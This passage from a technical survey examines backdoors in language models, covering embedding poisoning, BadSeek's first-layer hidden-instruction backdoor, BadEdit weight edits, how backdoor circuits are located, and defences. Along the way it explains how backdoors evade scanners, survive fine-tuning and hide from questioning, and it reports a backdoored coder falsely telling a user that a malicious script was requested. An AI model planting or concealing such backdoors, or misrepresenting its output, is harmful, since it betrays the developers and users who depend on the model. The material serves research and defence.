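Such a vector probably exists because the classifier can already label reviews as negative. The embedding of a word like "dreadful" pushes the classification token towards that label, and a search that isn't limited to the vectors of real words can find one that pushes much harder. Lamparth and Reuel (2023) report in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* that backdoors planted by training the whole model also depend heavily on its input end.

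The table compares embedding poisoning with BadNet, the whole-model attack, when the attacker had the classifier's own training data. Amazon consists of product reviews, and in QQP the classifier decides whether two questions mean the same thing. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Accuracy of clean model | BadNet: ASR | BadNet: clean accuracy | One vector: ASR | One vector: clean accuracy |
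|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.55 | 100 | 91.51 | 100 | 92.55 |
| IMDB | 93.58 | 99.14 | 88.56 | 99.24 | 93.57 |
| Amazon | 97.03 | 100 | 96.42 | 100 | 97.00 |
| QNLI | 91.56 | 100 | 90.08 | 100 | 91.56 |
| QQP | 91.41 | 100 | 89.96 | 100 | 91.38 |

The losses of a few hundredths of a point presumably come from real texts that happen to contain the trigger. A developer who checks accuracy on clean data would therefore see almost no drop. BadNet, by contrast, lowered accuracy on IMDB by five points.

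The attacker doesn't need data from the classifier's task. Yang and colleagues repeated the search with passages from Wikipedia and still got an ASR of 100% on SST-2 with no loss of accuracy. BadNet, trained on the same kind of text, reached 81.5% and reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean reviews to 62.4%.

The attack was weaker when the attacker's texts were much shorter than the developer's. A vector learned from SST-2's short extracts flipped 73.1% of Amazon reviews, while one learned from long Wikipedia passages flipped 99.9%. An attacker can also repeat the procedure for several words. On a five-label version of SST, five triggers each produced their own label nearly every time, and accuracy on clean text didn't change.

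### Fine-tuning and pruning the poisoned classifier

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned poisoned models on clean reviews for three epochs. They compared embedding poisoning with BadNet and with the full version of RIPPLe, which replaces the trigger's embedding and then trains the whole model. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning, in per cent. Clean models had ASRs of 7.2% on SST-2 and 8.7% on IMDB.

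| Fine-tuned on | Poisoned with | BadNet | RIPPLe, full version | One vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 94.2 | 99.5 | 100 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 98.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 34.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 |

The one-vector backdoor survived in all four cases, but it did much better than BadNet in only one. The full version of RIPPLe survived about as well, though on IMDB it lowered clean accuracy by nearly five points, while embedding poisoning did not reduce it.

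The vector probably lasts because training corrects a word's embedding only when the word appears in the training text, and clean data rarely or never contains the trigger. Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor by changing the layers that process the vector. The size of those changes depends on the learning rate, and Yang and colleagues list low rates for these two datasets, 1e-5 and 2e-5. Li and colleagues found that whole-model backdoors also survived on SST-2 at 2e-5. Those backdoors began to fail at higher rates, which Yang and colleagues did not try.

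Pruning made little difference either. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, fine-pruning left the attack success rate of embedding poisoning at 100% on SST-2 and 98.1% on Amazon. The largest drop was on QNLI, from 96.2% to 91.2%. Whole-model backdoors with a one-word trigger stayed at practically 100% throughout, so confining the backdoor to one vector gave no extra protection against this defence.

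### A first layer that supplies its own instructions

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post from February 2025, presents BadSeek, a modified version of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The engineer who made it changed only the first decoder layer (the first transformer layer in a model that generates text) to preserve as much of the model's normal behaviour as possible. BadSeek has the same architecture and number of weights as the original.

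The attack concerns the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's messages. Let s be the developer's real system prompt and s′ a version that also contains a malicious instruction. If E looks up the embeddings and L is the original first layer, the attacker wants a new first layer L* such that

L*(E(s)) ≈ L(E(s′))

The second layer receives only the first layer's output vectors, not the text. Those vectors now resemble those the original model would have computed from s′, so the later, unaltered layers behave as if the developer had written the malicious instruction. Training therefore requires no examples of the malicious output. According to the post, it took fewer than 100 system prompts and half an hour on one graphics processor. As in the teapot example, the backdoor's circuit extends well beyond the altered layer.

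In the post's two examples, BadSeek adds a script from the engineer's own domain when it writes a web page, and classifies any email from that domain as safe when it screens for phishing. In *Show HN*, the engineer, sshh12, invited readers of the forum Hacker News to try the model. One reader reported that prompts copied from the blog post produced code without the script. Another got the script with an explanation that it was there "as per your requirement", although the request had not mentioned any such script.

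These are anecdotes, but the post gives no systematic figures, such as an attack success rate or benchmark results to support the statement that BadSeek otherwise behaves like the original. The engineer did not report testing the backdoor against clean fine-tuning or pruning, or comparing it with a whole-model version. Fine-tuning might change the first layer only slightly, as in BERT, but later layers could still learn to outweigh the first layer's signal.

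The post also predicts that an attacker could easily restrict the backdoor to a particular system prompt, so that it stays inactive in general testing, and that a reasoning model could have a similar backdoor that never shows in its written reasoning. Both predictions are plausible, but the examples don't demonstrate either.

### Comparing the weights with a clean copy

A defender who has the exact model the attacker started from can find either change by subtracting one model's weights from the other's. With embedding poisoning, the difference is zero everywhere except in one row of the embedding table. Each row belongs to a particular token, so the subtraction also reveals the trigger. The defender can then insert the word into a few reviews to see what it does. Copying the original row back removes the backdoor completely.

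Subtracting the original model's weights from BadSeek's shows that the first layer changed, but reveals little else. The layer has more than 200 million weights, and none of them corresponds to a trigger word or a malicious instruction. The blog post plots the differences to show how uninformative they are. It adds that a supplier could explain them as small improvements or as rounding errors from quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision. The second explanation would be weak, since quantisation normally affects many layers. The defender could restore the original first layer without understanding the change, but here that would just recreate the original model.

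Even a much smaller change can be hard to interpret. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked AI models to plant backdoors by editing weights directly, without any training. GPT-6 Astra backdoored a small Qwen news classifier by changing 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total. Training the whole classifier on poisoned data changed 99.84% of the weights, and both backdoors had an ASR of 100%. The direct edits were not confined to the input end of the model. In another edited Qwen model, Wang and colleagues found that the changes were concentrated in the final attention module and suggested how these might favour the attacker's label, but they concluded that the weight differences alone did not establish what caused the behaviour.

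Weight differences can be more readable than the BadSeek post suggests. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses singular value decomposition to break the change in a weight matrix into separate directions, ranked by size. The method records how strongly ordinary inputs activate the largest directions and flags any input whose activation falls outside the usual range. Across 13 backdoored models, it flagged between 44% and 100% of triggered outputs and less than 1.2% of benign ones.

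This method wouldn't detect a poisoned embedding, because it reads only the output matrices of the attention heads and MLPs, which embedding poisoning leaves unchanged. BadSeek's first layer does contain such matrices, but if the hidden instruction is active in every message an application handles, its effects may become part of the range the method treats as normal.

If the clean copy is an earlier version of the model, such as the original BERT, legitimate training has changed many embeddings besides the trigger's. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by giving each word the score

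‖δ‖ / log max(f, 20)

where δ is the change in the word's embedding and f is how often the word occurs in normal text. Common words move further during ordinary training, and the division corrects for this. In the example they plotted, the trigger scored 0.4353 and all the other words scored below 0.1. The step of Fine-mixing that restores suspicious embeddings uses this score to choose them.

Restoring the suspicious embeddings helps a great deal against embedding poisoning. On SST-2, Fine-mixing without this step reset about 60% of the weights at random and still left an ASR of 44.6%. With the step, the ASR fell to 14.3%. Another variant keeps the weights that have moved the most. Its ASR was 100% without the step, presumably because it kept the attacker's replacement vector, and 13.6% with it.

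With this step included, the one-vector backdoor was usually at least as easy to remove as the whole-model ones. The table gives ASRs for one-word triggers after Fine-mixing, in per cent.

| Dataset | One vector | Whole-model, added to a clean classifier | Whole-model, poisoned from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 22.8 |
| IMDB | 7.3 | 9.1 | 66.2 |
| Amazon | 5.9 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
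| QQP | 15.4 | 56.9 | 69.4 |
| QNLI | 29.5 | 21.8 | 30.7 |

An attacker who knows about the defence can penalise changes to the trigger's embedding during whole-model poisoning, which forces more of the backdoor into other weights. This raised the attack success rate after Fine-mixing from 14.2% to 21.9% on SST-2. An attacker who changes only the embedding can't do this.

### Searching without a clean copy

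Without a clean copy for comparison, the most obvious way to search the embedding table is to look for vectors of unusual length. This would find nothing here, because Yang and colleagues rescaled the poisoned vector to its original length after every training step. The vector might still point in an unusual direction, which they did not check.

More recent work shows that a malicious embedding can look ordinary by other measures too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, added one token to a model's vocabulary with an embedding designed to be harmless in that model. When a developer copies the token into a second model with a standard conversion tool, the converted embedding makes the second model produce the token in its answers. The planted embedding fell in the middle of the normal range on a statistical test and evaded Magikarp, a scanner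 for abnormal tokens, in all 20 pairs of models. This is only indirect evidence about embedding poisoning, because the planted token is an output rather than a trigger and its embedding doesn't need to have any effect in the scanned model. A poisoned trigger embedding must strongly affect the scanned model, which may make it harder to disguise.

Testing how each word affects the model's output is more promising than examining the word's vector. Yang and colleagues recommend essentially the same vocabulary search as Kurita and colleagues, but limited to rare words. They expect it to find most triggers but do not report testing it.

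Among the text filters that Zhang and colleagues tested on SST-2, ONION reduced the ASR of embedding poisoning to 20.3%, much lower than the ASR it left for the two whole-model backdoors. STRIP and RAP worked much better than ONION against those two backdoors but left the ASR of embedding poisoning at 100%. The backdoor's location may not be the only reason for these differences, because the researchers planted the embedding backdoor with different settings from the others.

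There are far fewer ways to detect BadSeek. Searching the vocabulary is a poor fit because the trigger can be a type of task or a particular system prompt instead of a word. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method on a model's weights alone, without subtracting a clean copy, and the results ranged from perfect detection to near chance depending on the model. In the blog post, sshh12 concedes that asking BadSeek for its instructions exposes the hidden one, but argues that an attacker could easily train the model to recite the real system prompt instead. When a Hacker News reader asked how to guard against such a model other than by using trusted sources, sshh12 had no good answer.

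## Where backdoors end up when the whole model is trained

Ordinary training on poisoned data changes almost every weight, as it did in Wang and colleagues' news classifier, but the backdoor may still depend on a very small part of the model. If so, an attacker who trains the whole model produces a localised backdoor without trying to, and whole-model poisoning is less different from localised poisoning than it sounds.

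Lamparth and Reuel looked for the backdoor mechanism in a three-layer toy model with 338,000 parameters and in GPT-2 Medium, an openly released model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. In both cases they poisoned 3% of the training examples.

### Taking a toy model apart

The toy model's language has no grammar. Its texts are strings of words from lists of 250 positive and 250 negative words, plus 250 neutral words in one version. Each word normally has the same sentiment as the one before it. The trigger is a positive word, but in the poisoned texts negative words follow it.

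Lamparth and Reuel measured the backdoor by giving the model two words and calculating the share of negative words among the ten most likely next words. After two ordinary positive words, the share was 0.01. After a positive word and the trigger, it was 0.23 in the version with neutral words and 0.35 in the version without, so the backdoor had a real but weak effect.

They then applied mean ablation, which replaces a module's output with its average output on texts that don't contain the trigger. Later layers still receive a plausible vector, but the module can no longer pass on anything specific to the trigger. If the negative share falls sharply, the backdoor depended on that module.

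The logit lens instead takes the output of a single module and turns it into next-token scores, using the model's own final conversion step. This shows which words would score highest if the model had only that module's output. The table gives both results for the version with neutral words. Ranges cover the four attention heads in a layer.

| Module | Negative share after ablating the module | Negative share in the module's own output |
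|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Layer 1 MLP | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer 2 attention | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Layer 2 MLP | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Layer 3 attention | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| Layer 3 MLP | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Unchanged model | 0.23 | – |

Ablating any of the three MLPs removed the effect. Ablating the first attention module did too, but it also made the output incoherent, so this result is weak evidence about the backdoor. Ablating the attention modules of layers 2 and 3 strengthened the backdoor. In the version without neutral words, however, ablating the third attention module cut the negative share from 0.35 to 0.08.

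The layer 2 MLP is odd because the backdoor needs it, yet its own output favours only positive words. Presumably it writes something that the layer 3 MLP uses. The logit lens can't show this because it ignores what later modules do with an output. The backdoor needs the MLP in every layer, so the toy results suggest that it depends more on the type of module than on depth.

Lamparth and Reuel also tried causal patching, in which they replaced a module's output on triggered text with its output on two ordinary positive words. The negative share fell to between 0.00 and 0.03 whichever module they chose, and they concluded that the replacement disrupted the model too much to single out any module.

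Lamparth and Reuel also froze modules during the poisoning to see whether the backdoor could form without changes to them. With the MLPs frozen, the model still learned a backdoor, but training took 50% longer and the negative share was 60% lower. The best backdoors formed when MLPs were trained, especially when little besides the embeddings and the first MLP was trained. So in this model, restricting training to the input end would not have weakened the backdoor and might have strengthened it. They did not test whether such a backdoor would survive clean fine-tuning better.

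### Replacing an MLP with one or two directions

Ablating a module can show that a backdoor needs it, but not what it contributes. Lamparth and Reuel therefore replaced the MLPs with crude substitutes and checked whether the backdoor returned, a method they call PCP (principal component projection) ablation.

They first run many texts through the model and collect the module's outputs. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these outputs vary most. Keeping the r most important directions, a₁ to aᵣ, each of length 1, they replace the whole module with

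f(h) = σ₁(a₁ · h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂ · h)a₂ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ · h)aᵣ

where h is the vector that enters the module. The product aᵢ · h measures how far h already points along a direction, and the scaling factor σᵢ sets how strongly the substitute pushes along it. If a₁ · h is 3 and σ₁ is 2, the substitute adds 6 units of a₁ to the residual stream. Halving σ₁ halves the push, and a negative σ₁ reverses it. The formula amounts to multiplying h by a single matrix of rank r, with no nonlinear step. Once the directions are fixed, the scaling factors are the only numbers left to adjust.

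In the toy model without neutral words, a single direction could replace the first MLP. The negative share after the trigger stayed at 0.35, and the results for ordinary word pairs were almost the same. The exact match is weak evidence because an automatic search had chosen the scaling factor to reproduce the original scores. Changing the factor afterwards gave better evidence. The backdoor disappeared at 60% of the fitted value, and the negative share was 0.20 at 80% and 0.42 at 110%, with no change on the other inputs. A similar substitute for the second attention module had little influence on the backdoor, even when its factors varied more widely.

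The substitute made the model's general predictions worse, raising validation loss (the error on texts held back from training) from 5.46 to 6.25. Replacing the third MLP instead did not raise the loss.

One edit to the version with neutral words did more damage. It reversed one of two scaling factors and halved the other. The share of negative outputs after the trigger rose from 0.23 to 0.41, but after two ordinary negative words it fell from 1.00 to 0.08, so the model had nearly lost the ability to continue a negative text. The directions that carried the backdoor evidently also carried ordinary negative sentiment.

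### The same search in GPT-2 Medium

For GPT-2 Medium, the poisoned examples were paragraphs from books with a three-word trigger followed later by a highly toxic sentence. Lamparth and Reuel's ASR here is the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigned to the model's output, not the share of successful inputs. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without. The table shows how mean ablation of one module at a time changed the ASR with the trigger.

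| Layer | Attention ablated | MLP ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Ablating modules in layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect, and ablating either module in layer 1 broke the model's language. That leaves the MLPs of layers 2, 3, 4 and 6, all in the first quarter of the model. None of them contains the whole backdoor. Ablating the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together gave an ASR of 0.12, hardly lower than the 0.13 from layer 3 alone.

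PCP ablation was less successful than in the toy model. Replacing the layer 2 and layer 3 MLPs with linear substitutes of two directions each gave an ASR of 0.19 or 0.07, depending on the scaling factors, and raised validation loss from 3.25 to about 3.35. Inserting the same kind of substitutes into a clean GPT-2 Medium produced only a weak backdoor, with an ASR of 0.03, or 0.06 when the trigger's embeddings were also edited. The early MLPs and the embeddings matter to the backdoor, but two linear substitutes fall far short of reproducing the full mechanism.

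A defender could in principle use the scaling factors to weaken a backdoor. The defender can collect the activations without knowing the trigger, as long as it occurs somewhere in the data. Choosing the factors is harder, because the defender has to measure whether the backdoor is getting weaker.

### Freezing an MLP as a defence

The last experiment on GPT-2 Medium is about a developer who fine-tunes a clean model on data that might be poisoned. This developer could freeze some modules so that the poisoned examples can't change them. The ASR after fine-tuning was:

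- 0.29 with nothing frozen
- 0.14 with the layer 2 MLP frozen
- 0.14 with the layer 13 MLP frozen
- 0.12 with the layer 16 MLP frozen
- 0.12 with the layer 22 MLP frozen
- 0.10 with the embeddings and the layer 2 and 3 MLPs frozen

Validation loss stayed at 3.24 or 3.25 throughout, so the protection barely hurt the model's performance. But freezing an MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 worked as well as freezing the one in layer 2, although ablation had revealed no important modules that deep in the model. Where a backdoor ends up under unrestricted training is evidently a poor guide to which module a defender should freeze. Lamparth and Reuel's explanation is that freezing a module changes what training can do in the rest of the model. Freezing may also mainly delay the backdoor, as it did in the toy model, in which case longer training might raise the ASR again.

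They suggest that fine-tuning with LoRA adapters on the attention modules alone should be safer for the same reason. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) offers some support, since LoRA withstood a range of backdoor attacks better than full fine-tuning. But LoRA does not guarantee safety. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter models with rank-16 adapters and reached ASRs of 76% to 100%.

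### Language-switching backdoors in Gaperon

GPT-2 Medium's backdoor was weak and came from a short round of fine-tuning. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes models with much stronger backdoors, released partly as test material for backdoor research. They are French and English models of roughly 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. One three-word Latin phrase makes them continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The researchers planted both backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The data included 25,600 poisoned texts for each phrase, scattered among trillions of tokens, and the model trained on each of them once. The two triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and more than 98% of the time in the larger ones.

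Multilingual models already have attention heads that help determine the output language. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* whether backdoor triggers work through those heads or new ones.

To find the heads that respond to a trigger, they gave the model an English text followed by a fake Latin phrase of the same length as the real one. They then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and recorded how much likelier the first token y of the French or German continuation became:

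Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

To find the ordinary language heads, they used no trigger. They averaged each head's output over texts in French, for example, and inserted that average while the model read the same texts in English. In each case they kept the ten heads with the largest Δ.

They compared the two lists by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number of different heads on either. Suppose that two lists of ten have four heads in common. Together they contain 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 different heads, so the index is 4/16, or 0.25. If x is the number in common, the index is x/(20 − x), which makes moderate-looking values mean quite a lot of overlap:

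| Heads on both lists | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1 |

Across the three model sizes and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which corresponds to three to six shared heads out of ten. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would usually share none, and their expected index is below 0.01.

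Poisoning did not create these language heads. Lasnier and colleagues also listed heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in Gaperon, and found many of the same ones. The head with the most overlap also produced similar outputs for a trigger and for ordinary text in the trigger's language, though the similarity was weak for French in the smallest model.

However, the backdoor may not need the heads that appear on both lists. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that inserting a signal into a run that lacks it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while removing the signal from a run that has it tests whether the component is necessary. The Jaccard figures come from the first kind of test. When Lasnier and colleagues ablated the overlapping heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in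 ordinary German contexts. For French, ablation had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce French. The evidence that the backdoor hijacks existing heads is therefore stronger for German than for French.

### The route from trigger to French

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French backdoor through the 8-billion-parameter model's 32 layers. They scored each component by how much of the trigger's effect it restored when they had replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise:

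recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupt) / (D_clean − D_corrupt)

D is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English tokens. The "clean" run has the intact trigger, the "corrupt" run has noise in place of the trigger, and the "patched" run is the corrupt run with one component's original output restored.

Attention heads in early layers, roughly 3 to 7, collect information from the trigger's nine tokens at the trigger's last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. The heads seem to assemble each Latin word first and then combine the words, mostly regardless of order. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five wrong word orders, and 70% of the time when the words were completely reversed. Scrambling the tokens across words mostly stopped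 it from working.

The signal then stays at that one position through the middle of the model, in a form unlike ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell French from English text using the residual stream. They classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, although disrupting the signal there would still have stopped the switch to French. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into high scores for French words, which accounts for about 63% of the effect.

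This differs from GPT-2 Medium, where early MLPs mattered most and late modules hardly mattered. The two backdoors have different triggers and behaviours, and one was introduced in pretraining and the other in fine-tuning, so there is no reason to expect a universal location. Both models recognise the trigger in their early layers, though. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that the critical layer can change even within one model. The original backdoor depended most on layer 18, but after the researchers planted additional backdoors, the critical layer was layer 4. Single heads in the critical layers also mattered far more than in Gaperon, and ablating one lowered the ASR by 38% to 60%.

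### Concentrated but not separate

A backdoor is concentrated if a few components account for most of its effect, and separate if those components do little else. Gaperon's French backdoor is concentrated at the end, where one MLP accounts for most of the effect, but that MLP also produces ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the backdoor completely by corrupting the last trigger position at any layer, but this could also turn the output into nonsense because the model predicts the next token from that position.

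An attacker may get this entanglement without trying to. As in the teapot example, the model already has the ability that the backdoor uses, so the easiest thing for training to add is a part that recognises the trigger and connects it to that ability. If the model could not otherwise produce the backdoor's behaviour, the backdoor might need more new parts, but none of these experiments tested this.

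Because the backdoor borrows components the model already has, a search for components that do nothing on normal text could miss much of it. A search for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it too. For removal, the question is whether the new part can be cut out while leaving the borrowed part in place.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried to separate the two with sparse autoencoders. These small networks re-express a model's activations using a large set of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on general text or ordinary requests to translate into the same language.

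At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream identified the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream gave useful control. Ablating a selected set of them cut the rate of triggered French from 82% to 3%, and ablating another set cut triggered German from 92% to zero. One attention feature identified the French trigger perfectly, yet ablating the candidate features in that attention output did not reduce the switching at all.

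This is the best evidence so far that the trigger's signal is separable from the language ability it exploits, because the selection excluded features that ordinary translation also uses. It isn't conclusive, since a fall in triggered French doesn't show that ordinary French is unharmed. The experiment also relied on knowing the trigger. When Antoun and colleagues trained the autoencoders on data without the trigger, they still found features that could switch the model into French or German more than 90% of the time. But at layer 15, those autoencoders reproduced the activations so imperfectly that the backdoor mostly stopped working before anyone ablated a feature, so the experiment could not show which features carried the trigger.

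Ablating whole attention heads is less precise than ablating features. Yu and colleagues ablated the 32 heads most involved in each of their backdoors, about 3% of the total. The attack success rate fell from 76% to 4% in the best case, but only from 100% to 91% in the worst. A replication, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, found that removing such heads also worsened the models' answers to ordinary questions.

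## BadEdit: rewriting the weights of a few layers

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) plants a backdoor by calculating new weights for two or three MLPs instead of the usual training on poisoned examples. It treats the backdoor as a fact to write into the model, and adapts a method for correcting facts, such as which city a landmark is in.

### An MLP as a store of keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested how far the key and value vectors of an MLP's neurons behave like entries in a memory. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the pattern was often just a shared last word, while neurons in the upper layers responded more to topics,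 such as television programmes.

A typical text activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, though. In at least 68% of cases, the top-ranked word in a layer's combined output was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron. An MLP therefore rarely retrieves just one entry.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the neurons' joint activity as the key. In their version, k is the list of firing strengths of all the neurons in an MLP, and the MLP's output matrix W turns it into a value, v = Wk. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, they compute k at the last token of "Space Needle" and search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". They then change W so that it maps k to v*. The simplest such change is

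W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v*. For any other key q, the output shifts by (v* − Wk) times (k · q)/(k · k). If q is orthogonal to k, the output stays the same, and if the ratio is 0.1, the output shifts by a tenth as much as it does for k. The edit has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row, although it may alter every entry in W. Meng and colleagues' actual method, ROME, also takes into account which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit changes their outputs less.

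### From one fact to a backdoor

A trigger can appear in any text. By the middle of the model, attention heads have mixed information from earlier words into the trigger's vector, so no single key represents it. BadEdit therefore takes a separate key from each poisoned example, and finds for each one a value that makes the attacker's output as likely as possible. If K_b and V_b are these keys and values, and K and V are those that the model already uses for ordinary text, the task is to find the change Δ that minimises

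‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖

The first term is small when ordinary text still produces its old outputs, and the second is small when triggered text produces the outputs the attacker wants. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to scattered points, so a formula gives the weight change directly. Because the two terms are hard to solve together, Li, Li and colleagues calculated one weight change from the poisoned examples and another from clean versions of the same examples, then added the two.

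BadEdit changes weights in layers 15 to 17 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and in layers 5 to 7 of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The edited matrices contain about 2% of GPT-2 XL's weights and 3% of GPT-J's, far more than the fewer than ten neurons that Lazarus changes. With 15 poisoned examples and at most 15 clean ones, the change to each matrix has a rank of at most 30, whereas an unrestricted change to one of GPT-2 XL's matrices could have a rank of 1,600.

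The choice of layers came from causal tracing, a noise-and-restore test like the one Kulumba and colleagues used on Gaperon's French backdoor. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found the strongest effect at the end of the subject's name, around layer 15. But BadEdit worked almost equally well anywhere from layer 15 to layer 35. It was notably weaker in the first ten layers and the last five.

### The original results

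The table gives BadEdit's ASR in per cent, before and after clean fine-tuning of the whole model. AGNews is a set of news articles sorted by topic. CounterFact consists of factual statements, here about people's native languages, and ConvSent consists of prompts for the model's opinion on various subjects. The fine-tuning used the task's full clean training set for the first two tasks and Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, for the others.

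| Task | Output with the trigger | GPT-2 XL: before | GPT-2 XL: after | GPT-J: before | GPT-J: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | "Negative" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 |
| AGNews | "Sports" | 99.95 | 99.9 | 100 | 85.1 |
| CounterFact | "Hungarian" | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.97 | 99.9 |
| ConvSent | A negative opinion | 96.4 | 82.5 | 96.9 | 84.4 |

The edit took two minutes on GPT-2 XL and just over six on GPT-J. It also did little damage. When the prompt included a few solved examples, GPT-2 XL's accuracy on clean SST-2 reviews fell from 86.12% to 86.08%. Its score on CoQA, an unrelated test of answering questions about a passage, fell from 44.5% to 44.3%, while training with BadNet on all 67,349 SST-2 examples reduced it to 31.6%. The results without solved examples are weaker evidence, because the unedited GPT-2 XL classified only 57.8% of SST-2 reviews correctly, not far above chance.

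The backdoor's ASR on SST-2 fell from 100% to 61.5% in GPT-2 XL and 58.3% in GPT-J when the prompt offered "Bad" as the label instead of "Negative". The edit seems to have linked the trigger partly to the word "Negative" and not just to the idea of a bad review.

BadEdit's backdoor looks much more persistent than those of the other attacks. On ConvSent, BadNet's ASR was initially about as high, at 98.1% in GPT-2 XL and 95.5% in GPT-J, but the same fine-tuning reduced it to 14.4% and 11.5%. However, this version of BadNet was trained on only the same 15 examples, and it also affected inputs without the trigger. In GPT-J, it changed the sentiment of 73% of the model's answers to such inputs. On SST-2, BadNet trained on the full dataset had an ASR above 99%, but Li, Li and colleagues report no fine-tuning results for it.

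One of their comparisons suggests that confining a backdoor to a few layers isn't enough for it to survive fine-tuning. They adapted Li, Song and colleagues' layerwise poisoning to train only GPT-2 XL's first five layers, again on 15 examples. Its ASR on SST-2 fell from 91.2% to 4.8% after fine-tuning.

The BadEdit paper does not test whether a defender could find the edit in the weights. This should be easy with a reference model, because only two or three matrices differ, each by a change of very low rank. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME edit can help identify the edited layer. BadEdit's changes have a higher rank, so the same technique may not work as well.

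### Do edited facts survive fine-tuning?

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J may have been favourable models for the persistence test. BadEdit's calculation comes from MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes many facts at once across several layers. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, wrote 100 facts into each of several models with MEMIT and then fine-tuned all the weights on reasoning questions. The share of facts that the model gave correctly changed as follows:

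- GPT-J: 99.1% to 98.0%
- GPT-2 XL: 80.0% to 81.2%
- Llama 2 7B: 86.0% to 22.7%

With a LoRA adapter instead, GPT-2 XL fell to 58.4%. Li, Li and colleagues tested persistence with full fine-tuning on the two GPT models, the combination in which MEMIT's edits lasted best. They also used BadEdit to plant backdoors in Llama 2 models, with ASRs above 90%, but did not fine-tune those models.

Even in GPT-2 XL, edits do not always survive fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that facts edited into the model faded much faster than facts it had learned in pretraining. In one case, they edited the model to say that Apple had developed Windows Mobile 6.5, and it gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. After two passes of fine-tuning on unrelated web text, its most likely answer was "Intel", not "Apple" or the original answer,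 "Microsoft".

A backdoor could still outlast an edited fact, because its trigger hardly ever appears in clean data.

### High persistence, low success

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared BadEdit on newer models with three attacks that train all the weights: BadNet, BadNet-CE, which first searches for a trigger that the model learns easily, and their own attack, P-Trojan. They planted the backdoors using SST-2 and then fine-tuned each model twice on clean data, first on SST-2 reviews and then on mathematics and programming problems. For the two larger models, they also included some clean reviews in the second round.

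Each cell gives the ASR in per cent at release, after the first round and after the second.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 → 70 → below 30 | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
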